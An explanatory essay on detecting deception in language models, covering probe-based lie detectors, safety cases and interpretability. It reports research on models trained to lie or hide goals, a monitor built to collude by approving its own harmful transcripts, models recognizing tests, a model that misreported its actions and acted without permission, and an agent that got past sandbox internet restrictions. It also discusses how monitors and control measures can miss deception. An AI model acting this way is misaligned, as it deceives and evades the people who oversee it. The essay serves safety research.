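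The probes failed for different reasons. When the group prompted a model to keep the secret about gender instead of training it to, the Goldowsky-Dill probe was still at chance, so it could not detect this sort of lie even without the training. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, so the training itself seems to have caused its failure on the trained one.

Part of the collapse also came from a misplaced threshold, which had been chosen on everyday conversations. On the trained models, the Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUROC of 0.75, well above chance, so its scores still contained some information about which models were lying. An auditor could move the threshold using a few confirmed lies from the model, but would then already have made the main discovery, that the model lies.

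### What counts as a deceptive example?

A probe can only be as good as the labels on its training and test data. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody yet has enough reliable labels. They see three obstacles to labelling strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

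Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to fool its owner, or may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice need not be trying to make her believe anything.

Role play can also be mistaken for deception. In one popular benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who guards classified documents and has to tell the President whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its ramrod posture and steady voice, which suggests that it treated the prompt as a writing exercise. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such a prompt, it often suggested an AI safety researcher. A model that is playing a part may not be trying to deceive anyone, so a probe trained on such answers might learn to recognize acting instead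 of deception.

Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen and was hard to talk out of it. Smith and colleagues think it may have sincerely updated its belief about its identity, in which case the claim was false but not a lie.

This last problem affects a common way of labelling lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for example, counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got something wrong that it otherwise gets right. The label is sound only if the instruction didn't change the model's belief. Labels can also be wrong for more ordinary reasons. Cooney and colleagues had another model check one public dataset of lies told under pressure, and its judgments differed from the labels on 34 percent of the supposed lies.

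Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two early methods of reading a model's beliefs from its activations and found that both failed to generalize "in very basic ways". They also gave conceptual reasons to doubt that the methods would work even if language models have beliefs. They don't claim that models lack beliefs, and a shorter version of the paper, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, argues that the usual arguments for that conclusion rest on a philosophical mistake.

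The two-feature example shows why belief is hard to probe for. Researchers can label whether a statement is true, but they can't directly label whether the model believes it. On easy facts, what is true, what the model believes and what most people would say nearly always coincide, so a probe trained on those facts could be tracking any of the three.

One partial remedy is to label a model's replies using its written reasoning, but then any deception the model doesn't write down is labeled honest. Another is to train a belief into the model, as Cooney and colleagues did, but researchers still have to check that the training worked. This check requires finding out what a model believes while it denies believing it, which is already a kind of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases in which one of their methods succeeds.

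Smith and colleagues accept that a probe trained on simple lies might generalize to strategic ones, but they object that nobody could currently show that it had. This matters because a company is unlikely to delay a product based on a detector that has never been tested on a confirmed strategic lie.

### Does deception have a common sign?

Even with perfect labels, a detector can generalize only if something inside the model is reliably present when the model deceives. Smith and colleagues use a chess program to show how this condition can fail. The program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack, without having any component that represents them. Each attack results from the program's search for good moves, so a probe would have no such component to detect, even though an opponent could learn to expect the attacks. Smith and colleagues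 don't think language models work quite like this, but they expect simpler kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms tailored to them.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether probes trained on one kind of deception can detect other kinds in four Gemma 3 models. In the largest model, a probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 1.00 on new examples of the same kind, 0.46 on lies told by characters, and 0.15 on statements that contradicted the model's estimated beliefs. Reading the activations at a different layer didn't help.

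Kumar also rejects the idea that deception lies along a single direction, but the evidence given doesn't support this. Kumar's reason is that the direction in which activations vary most gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. An ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, though, and Kumar's probes scored nearly perfectly within each kind of deception. Their failure to carry over from one kind to another is much better evidence against a common sign of deception, although it comes from one preprint by one author and covers one family of models.

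In the same study, the model ignored the order to lie and gave the right answer in 29 to 41 percent of the examples labelled deceptive. The probe separated these from honest replies just as well as it separated real lies. It may be detecting the intention to deceive, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from its own experiments. But Kumar points out that the probe may only be recognizing the kind of prompt that asks for a lie, which would produce the same scores on this data.

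More varied training data can help probes generalize. In Kumar's largest model, probes trained on plain prose fell to chance when the replies were in unfamiliar styles, such as Shakespearean English. When the training data included four of the eight styles, the probes averaged 0.98 on the other four. So a probe may fail to generalize only because its training data was too narrow.

A detector's designers don't need to know how a model deceives, but they do need some reason to think its deceptions share a detectable feature. Knowing the mechanism would give them one. Another, probably easier to get, would be the detector's success on many kinds of deception that were absent from its training data.

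### Flagging and clearing

How much of this matters depends on how the detector's output is used. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among many, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G". They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one well out of reach.

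Under the weak hope, the detector flags replies for somebody to check. Suppose 1,000 of a million replies are deceptive, and a probe catches 73.2 percent of them with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. It flags 732 deceptive replies and 9,990 honest ones, so only about 7 percent of the flags are right. Even so, an investigator has to read only around 15 flagged replies to find a deceptive one, compared with 1,000 replies without the probe. A probe that responds to general misbehaviour would also work, because the investigator judges the replies on the evidence and not on the probe's output.

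Clearing a model means treating the detector's silence as evidence of honesty. The strength of that evidence is a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{deceptive})}{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{honest})} = \frac{1 - 0.732}{1 - 0.01} \approx 0.27$$

With these figures, when the probe doesn't flag a reply, the odds that the reply is deceptive fall to roughly a quarter of what they were. Ten unflagged replies in a row look like overwhelming evidence against deception, since a probe that independently misses 26.8 percent of deceptive replies would miss ten out of ten only about twice in a million.

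The calculation assumes that the model deceives in a way that the probe can detect. If a share q of its deception takes some other route, which never triggers the probe, the chance of a miss becomes

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{deceptive}) = 0.268\,(1 - q) + q$$

Nobody has measured q, so the chance of a miss could be anywhere from 26.8 percent to 100 percent. At 100 percent, the probe gives the same negative result for a deceptive model as for an honest one, so ten thousand negative results are no better evidence of honesty than one. To clear a model with confidence, an auditor needs evidence that the probe would detect every mechanism the model could use to deceive.

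One such route is to mislead with true statements. A child who broke a vase in the afternoon can mislead his mother by truthfully saying that he spent the whole morning in the garden. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, reports that some language models can reliably deceive in this way. A probe that responds only to falsehood can't be expected to detect such deception. The FAR.AI team suggests a way that a lie detector might still catch it. An auditor would ask whether the model had replied as the user would want if fully informed, supply the answer "yes" on the model's behalf, and check whether the detector flags that "yes" as a lie. The team says it is an open question whether detectors can work on answers that the model didn't choose itself.

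Redundancy can also affect flagging and clearing differently. If a model represents its deception in several places at once, redundancy helps with both, because a probe only needs to read one of them. If the pathways are backups and only one is active at a time, a probe may be reading an idle one. It can still flag deception whenever the model uses the pathway it reads, but an auditor can't rely on it to clear the model without covering the backups as well.

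Having many equally good probes is less of a problem. An auditor can run several at once for very little money, and replies on which the probes disagree are good candidates for careful review and a new label.

### One layer among several

Some people hope that interpretability will eventually let us clear models as well as flag them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that if we could look inside models, "we might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks", which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards. This hope is appealing because a clever deceptive model can give whatever answers its examiners want, but faking its internal workings seems much harder.

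Other interpretability researchers think this holds behavioural tests to a high standard and interpretability to a low one. Current interpretability tools miss things and make errors, and there are no known correct explanations to check their results against. Models also seem to contain many uncommon, odd or partly learned rules alongside their tidy mechanisms. It is unclear how much of a model someone would have to understand to rule out deception. Understanding 90 percent would leave plenty of room for it, and perhaps 99.9 percent would too. These researchers think no existing line of research, on either models' internals or their behaviour, is likely to produce highly reliable safeguards against a system much more intelligent than the people examining it.

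The same researchers still want interpretability as one layer among several. Probes take almost no compute to run, so they can screen every reply and pass the suspicious ones to a slower check that takes more compute, such as a second model that reads the first one's reasoning. In the example above, the second check would read about 10,700 replies instead of a million. Researchers can also use tools that look inside a model to form hypotheses about strange behaviour, then test them by other means. An unreliable layer is worth having as long as it doesn't fail in all the same cases as the others.

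One reply is that we wouldn't have to understand the last 0.1 percent. We could run only the part of the model that we understand and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. This would be an excellent solution if anybody could do it, but current explanations fall far short of 99.9 percent, even for the small pieces of a model that they cover. Something harmful could also emerge from many parts that each look harmless.

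The FAR.AI team is more optimistic about looking inside the model, mainly because it has less faith in the alternatives. One alternative is to have a second model read transcripts, but that model has to be both capable and trustworthy. To show what could go wrong, the team built a model that judged the safety of transcripts accurately in nearly every case but approved its own transcripts when they contained help with biological weapons. A linear probe has no goals and can't collude. But the team admits that whether probes generalize is under-explored, and that deploying an untrusted model with lie detection as the only protection would be risky.

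Others object that safeguards which depend on a model's written reasoning may not last, because future models may reason in a form that nobody can read. They would put more effort into restricting what a model can do, whether or not it is deceptive. They also doubt that evidence from inside a network would persuade anybody who hadn't seen the model misbehave. A model built by the FAR.AI team illustrates this difficulty. It has a secret goal of using the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a physics question, and it convincingly denies this when asked. A probe might flag the denial as a lie, but somebody would still have to notice the model using the word to convince a sceptic.

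## Can a safety case rest on explanations that are not unique?

AI companies have to decide whether to continue training a model and whether to release it, even when their evidence about it is imperfect. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases for such decisions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) requires a system to be "acceptably safe", a lower bar than completely safe, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk. A safety case therefore doesn't need to establish how the model works unless one of its steps depends on it.

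### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system. An argument splits that claim into smaller ones, and evidence supports the smallest. *Safety Cases* (2024) draws this structure as a flow chart in a standard format called goal structuring notation. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are doubts that would make the argument fail even if all the evidence were accurate.

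Suppose a company wants to let an AI coding assistant work on its own software:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant is very unlikely to get a hidden backdoor into our software. |
| Argument | A backdoor gets in only if the assistant writes one and the reviewers miss it, and both are rare. |
| Evidence | The assistant wrote no backdoors in 10,000 test tasks. Reviewers caught 95 of the 100 backdoors that colleagues planted. |
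| Defeater | The assistant may have recognized the tests and behaved better in them than it would at work. |

Another 10,000 tasks of the same kind would not address that defeater, but interpretability might. Researchers could look for an internal signal that the model has recognized a test, suppress the signal and run the tasks again. If the assistant still wrote no backdoors, the doubt would be weaker. It would hardly matter whether their explanation of the signal was the only valid one, but the result would be much less reassuring if the model had a second way of recognizing tests.

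Some safety cases don't mention mechanisms at all. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns a system trained by having AI debaters argue against each other while a judge rewards the better answer. The developer has to defend four claims:

- Training has come close to an equilibrium, where neither side could do much better by changing its strategy.
- At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
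- Further training during use will keep the error rate below a stated limit.
- A system with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

If any of the four is false, the argument fails. The chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances:

$$P(\text{at least one claim is false}) \leq p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4$$

If there is a 5 percent doubt about each claim, the total doubt could be as high as 20 percent. The last claim also limits the argument to systems for which a low error rate is good enough, such as those that draft reports. The argument doesn't apply to a system that could do irreversible damage with a single mistake.

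### Why developers began to look inside

The simplest safety argument for a weak model is that it couldn't do the damage even if it tried. When AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, announced its work on safety cases, it justified relying on capability tests because the models of the time couldn't cause harms such as an irreversible loss of human control. This argument no longer works for every risk. In August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

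In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for an imaginary future model. The imagined developers can't rule out that the model could cause a catastrophe, deliberately underperform in capability tests, or undermine the people monitoring it. One of the sketches relied on mechanistic interpretability for the missing evidence.

The ambition behind that sketch was older. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, had set out long-term hopes for the field in a 2023 essay, "Interpretability Dreams". Researchers in this tradition hoped that a complete list of a model's features would let them show that a dangerous mechanism was absent, which is much harder than showing that one is present.

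### Presence, control and absence

The first of three claims about the coding assistant is that it contains a harmful mechanism. One example is enough to prove this. If researchers find a group of components that writes backdoors whenever a file mentions a certain customer, the claim is true whatever the rest of the network does, and it holds under every rival explanation of how the components do it. The researchers still need evidence that these components work this way in ordinary runs and that their method wouldn't have found a similar mechanism in a random network. The best evidence is a prompt that makes the assistant write the backdoor.

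A finding like this usually serves as a defeater in a safety case, and a single defeater may be enough to stop a release. Developers can make that decision without knowing which circuits caused the behavior. For example, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the *Wall Street Journal* on why OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

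"Removing this component prevents the behaviour" is a claim about control. The modest version is that removal stopped the backdoors on a stated set of prompts. Anyone with the weights can check this by removing the component and running the prompts, without a theory of what the component does. The refusal experiments of He and colleagues had this form. The researchers should also check for side effects, since the same component might help the assistant warn people about insecure code.

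Language models have backup components, so if removing one component stops a model from writing backdoors in tests, another might still start writing them in a situation that nobody tested. People often take the claim that removal prevents the behaviour to cover every input. That stronger claim is about the edited model, and it is true only if nothing left in that model can produce the behaviour.

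When a safety case claims that something is absent, such as "no mechanism in this model produces backdoors", a single counterexample refutes the claim. The evidence therefore has to cover every mechanism.

### Coverage without uniqueness

To support a claim that something is absent from a network, an explanation must cover everywhere it could be, but it does not need to be the only true explanation. Suppose a museum director wants to be sure that nobody can get in at night. She has two plans of the building that disagree about which inside walls hold up the roof, but both show the same five outside doors and no other way in. If they are right about the ways in, she can lock all five doors without finding out which plan is right about the walls. A third plan that left out the west wing could not show her that the building was secure, even if it were the only correct drawing of the east wing.

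In symbols, let M be the set of all pathways in the network that could affect the behaviour, K the set that researchers have examined, and F the set of explanations that fit their tests:

$$\text{coverage: } M \subseteq K \qquad\qquad \text{uniqueness: } |F| = 1$$

Neither condition implies the other, and the claim of absence depends on coverage:

| | One explanation fits | Several explanations fit |
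|---|---|---|
| **Every pathway examined** | Supported if the explanation makes every pathway harmless | Supported if all the explanations make every pathway harmless |
| **Some pathways not examined** | Not supported | Not supported |

A complete account of the whole network would provide coverage, and a defender of the uniqueness requirement might reply that "the one true mechanism" always meant such an account. But the coverage would come from completeness rather than uniqueness, so two complete accounts that agreed about the danger would support a safety case just as well.

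Non-identifiability can still make coverage harder to achieve. If two explanations disagree about whether a component can affect the output at all, researchers don't know whether they have to examine it. They could treat it as a possible pathway and examine it anyway. This takes time, possibly a great deal in a large model, but they don't have to choose between the explanations.

Behavioural tests have a coverage problem of their own. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, the safety researcher Joshua Clymer points out that a fault can be too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to appear in use. Suppose the assistant writes a backdoor in one task out of 100,000. The chance that 10,000 test tasks reveal nothing is

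$$(1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.905$$

The assistant would pass testing about nine times out of ten, and then write about ten backdoors in its first million tasks at work. People hope interpretability will catch rare failures that testing misses, but it only helps if the analysis identifies the pathway that causes them.

Engineers can sometimes cover every pathway to a harm without examining any of them. A model running on a computer with no internet connection can't attack a website from that computer, however many mechanisms the model contains. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues that frontier training should take place without live internet access. To prevent access, the company uses restricted sandboxes, virtual machines and barriers around the whole cluster.

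A safety case that relies on containment has to show that the model has no way out, rather than that something is absent from the model itself. That still requires checking every possible route. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. People designed those restrictions and can read the code, so checking them is probably easier than checking learned weights. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, and it no longer wants to rely on sandboxing alone.

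### What OpenAI puts in its safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment inside or outside the company.

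The technical part covers training models to behave as intended, containing them, and monitoring what they do. For example, developers should look for training tasks that reward cheating and keep agents' records where nobody can alter them. They should also track whether models recognize that they are being tested, which is the defeater in the coding example.

Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that OpenAI's guidelines ask researchers to trace the cause of serious incidents in the training process. They should do this through targeted ablations, which remove one thing at a time, or by resampling, which runs the model again to see how its behaviour varies. Finding such a cause can be useful even if the circuit stays unknown. For example, if a broken grading program rewarded the model for cheating, the company can fix the program.

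OpenAI uses information from inside its models mainly to raise alarms. Classifiers read the activations at every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model produces, and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. Help Net Security reports that the investigators then review the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The whole system adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of what it monitors. This kind of monitoring supports the claim that someone will probably notice a problem, which is weaker than the claim that the model has none.

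In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with outside assessors whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will look into whether models could covertly work against their developers, which it calls subversion. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the four claims that Apollo will assess, and each needs a different kind of coverage:

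| Claim, in short | What the evidence has to cover |
|---|---|
| Training gave models no incentive for subversion | The tasks and rewards used in training |
| Strong tests don't bring out subversion | The tests themselves |
| Models haven't attempted it in internal use | Everything the models did there |
| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it | Every way a model might reason about it |

Most of these claims are about absence, but the first three concern training, tests or past use, and don't require a list of the model's mechanisms. The claim about tests is the easiest to support because it covers only the tests, while the claim about reasoning is the hardest because it includes reasoning that no model has produced yet. Another assessor, Goodfire, will analyse models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs.

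Mowshowitz welcomes the work but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. He also doubts that the September guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model, even if OpenAI followed them completely. One of his worries is that a list of known risks can be complete as far as its writers know and still leave out an important one.

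*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns of a human version of the same problem, in which people asked to argue for safety may reason towards the conclusion they want. OpenAI's guidelines sensibly have a member of another team write a dissent that looks for flaws in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it. Bu reports that the senior leaders who then review the case can each veto the run.

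### What should interpretability researchers aim for?

If developers mostly use internal evidence to warn of problems, researchers have to decide whether to improve those warnings or keep pursuing a fuller understanding of models. In their pragmatic programme of December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues judge methods by how well they perform on measurable tasks, and accept partial understanding as long as the methods work on real models.

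This suits claims of presence and control, because researchers can check them by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether a tool finds it, or by removing a component and seeing whether the behaviour stops. Claims of absence are much harder to check. Even if a tool finds 90 percent of planted behaviours, nobody knows whether behaviours that arise on their own are as easy to find.

Leo Gao defends a more ambitious programme, which he regards as a long-term bet. It aims to find circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, in the hope that deeper understanding will still apply when the models change. If either of two pathways can produce a backdoor behaviour, neither is necessary, and a circuit meets the standard only if it includes both. Researchers who adopt this standard therefore have reason to look for every pathway, but they may still not arrive at a unique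 explanation, because two people could agree on the full set of pathways and describe the computation differently.

Its weakness is that nobody is close to achieving it for a large model, and a partly finished decomposition may be worse than none if people trust it too much. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of this research.

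Other researchers would make debugging the goal of explanation. To fix a fault, a programmer has to locate it, change the right part of the program and check that the change broke nothing else. On this view, an explanation of a neural network need not be unique, as long as it supports the same steps on a stated set of inputs. Researchers would still have to search those inputs for cases where the behaviour occurs while the supposed mechanism is inactive, because any such case would mean that another pathway can produce the behaviour.

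That search directly tests coverage, which makes this the most useful of the proposals for a safety case. Its supporters don't expect anyone to prove that a language model will never produce harmful output, just as engineers can't prove that a web browser will never crash. Engineers can prove narrower things, such as that one routine never writes outside its own memory. Similar proofs work on small pieces of neural networks with simple arithmetic, and the attention heads of a language model are the main obstacle to going further.

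Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the whole approach in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule. A modern model's weights fill terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into a paragraph that a person can use. If someone could, they argue, the model wouldn't have needed to be so large. Compression would also tend to lose the unusual cases, where much of the danger lies.

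They support this with the field's record:

- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, hardly changed when researchers replaced some of a network's layers with random values.
- A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but responded to different kinds when researchers used another dataset.
- A study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, took months to find a group of components for one task. The components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
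- Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

The point about unusual cases is a good objection, especially to claims that a mechanism is absent, because the summary may leave out the thing that matters. It is a much weaker objection when a researcher claims to have found a backdoor mechanism, since that doesn't require summarizing the rest of the model. The argument about size is weaker, because a short explanation of how a model copies a word doesn't imply that a short program could do everything else the model does.

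Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which starts from patterns of activity across many neurons and adjusts those patterns directly. OpenAI's activation classifiers are probably closer to this than to circuit analysis, which supports their preference. Adjusting a pattern supports the claim that developers can control a model's behaviour, but a model with an adjusted "honesty" pattern could still deceive people through a mechanism that the pattern doesn't capture. Representation engineering therefore has the same difficulty as circuit analysis in showing that no such mechanism exists.

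### Do several explanations add up?

Since no single method provides coverage, a developer might combine several. Three analyses that all find nothing wrong with a model seem to make a stronger safety case than one would, but how much stronger depends on whether they can all fail for the same reason.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is harmful. Each of three analyses misses a harmful model 20 percent of the time and, for simplicity, none gives false alarms. If the analyses fail independently, the chance that all three miss a harmful model is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent.

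Now suppose that all three used the same prompts, and that for one harmful model in ten, the prompts never trigger the harmful behaviour. All three analyses will miss such a model. With s for the chance of this shared blind spot and r for each analysis's chance of missing a harmful model outside it, the chance that k analyses all miss is

$$P(\text{all miss}) = s + (1 - s)\,r^k$$

Here s is 0.1. To keep each analysis's overall miss rate at 20 percent, r has to be about 0.11. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a model is harmful after it has passed:

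| Analyses passed | All harmful models missed | Chance the model is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% |
| One | 20% | 2.2% |
| Three, independent | 0.8% | 0.09% |
| Three, shared blind spot | 10.1% | 1.1% |
| Ten, shared blind spot | 10.0% | 1.1% |

With the shared blind spot, three analyses still leave half the risk that one leaves, and seven more reduce it by almost nothing. A safety case that treated the analyses as independent when they shared prompts would understate the risk by a factor of about twelve.

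Non-unique explanations of the same network are especially likely to share an assumption. The search kept the 85 perfect XOR circuits because each gave the right output on the same four inputs, so their agreement on those inputs is no better evidence about the network than one circuit's success. The other 84 would add evidence only on a question the search hadn't already settled, such as what happens when someone overwrites a particular neuron.

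A developer who wants independent support should therefore vary whatever the analyses have in common. They could use new prompts, a different kind of intervention or a method that doesn't assume features are linear. A different type of evidence, such as a test of the sandbox, may help more than another circuit, because a hidden trigger in the model doesn't make the sandbox test less accurate.

How checks are combined also matters. In the monitoring system described above, investigators review only the actions that the classifiers flag. If the classifiers flag 90 percent of dangerous actions and the investigators recognize 90 percent of those, the system catches 81 percent. If both checked every action and their mistakes were independent, at least one would catch 99 percent, but the investigators would have far more to read.
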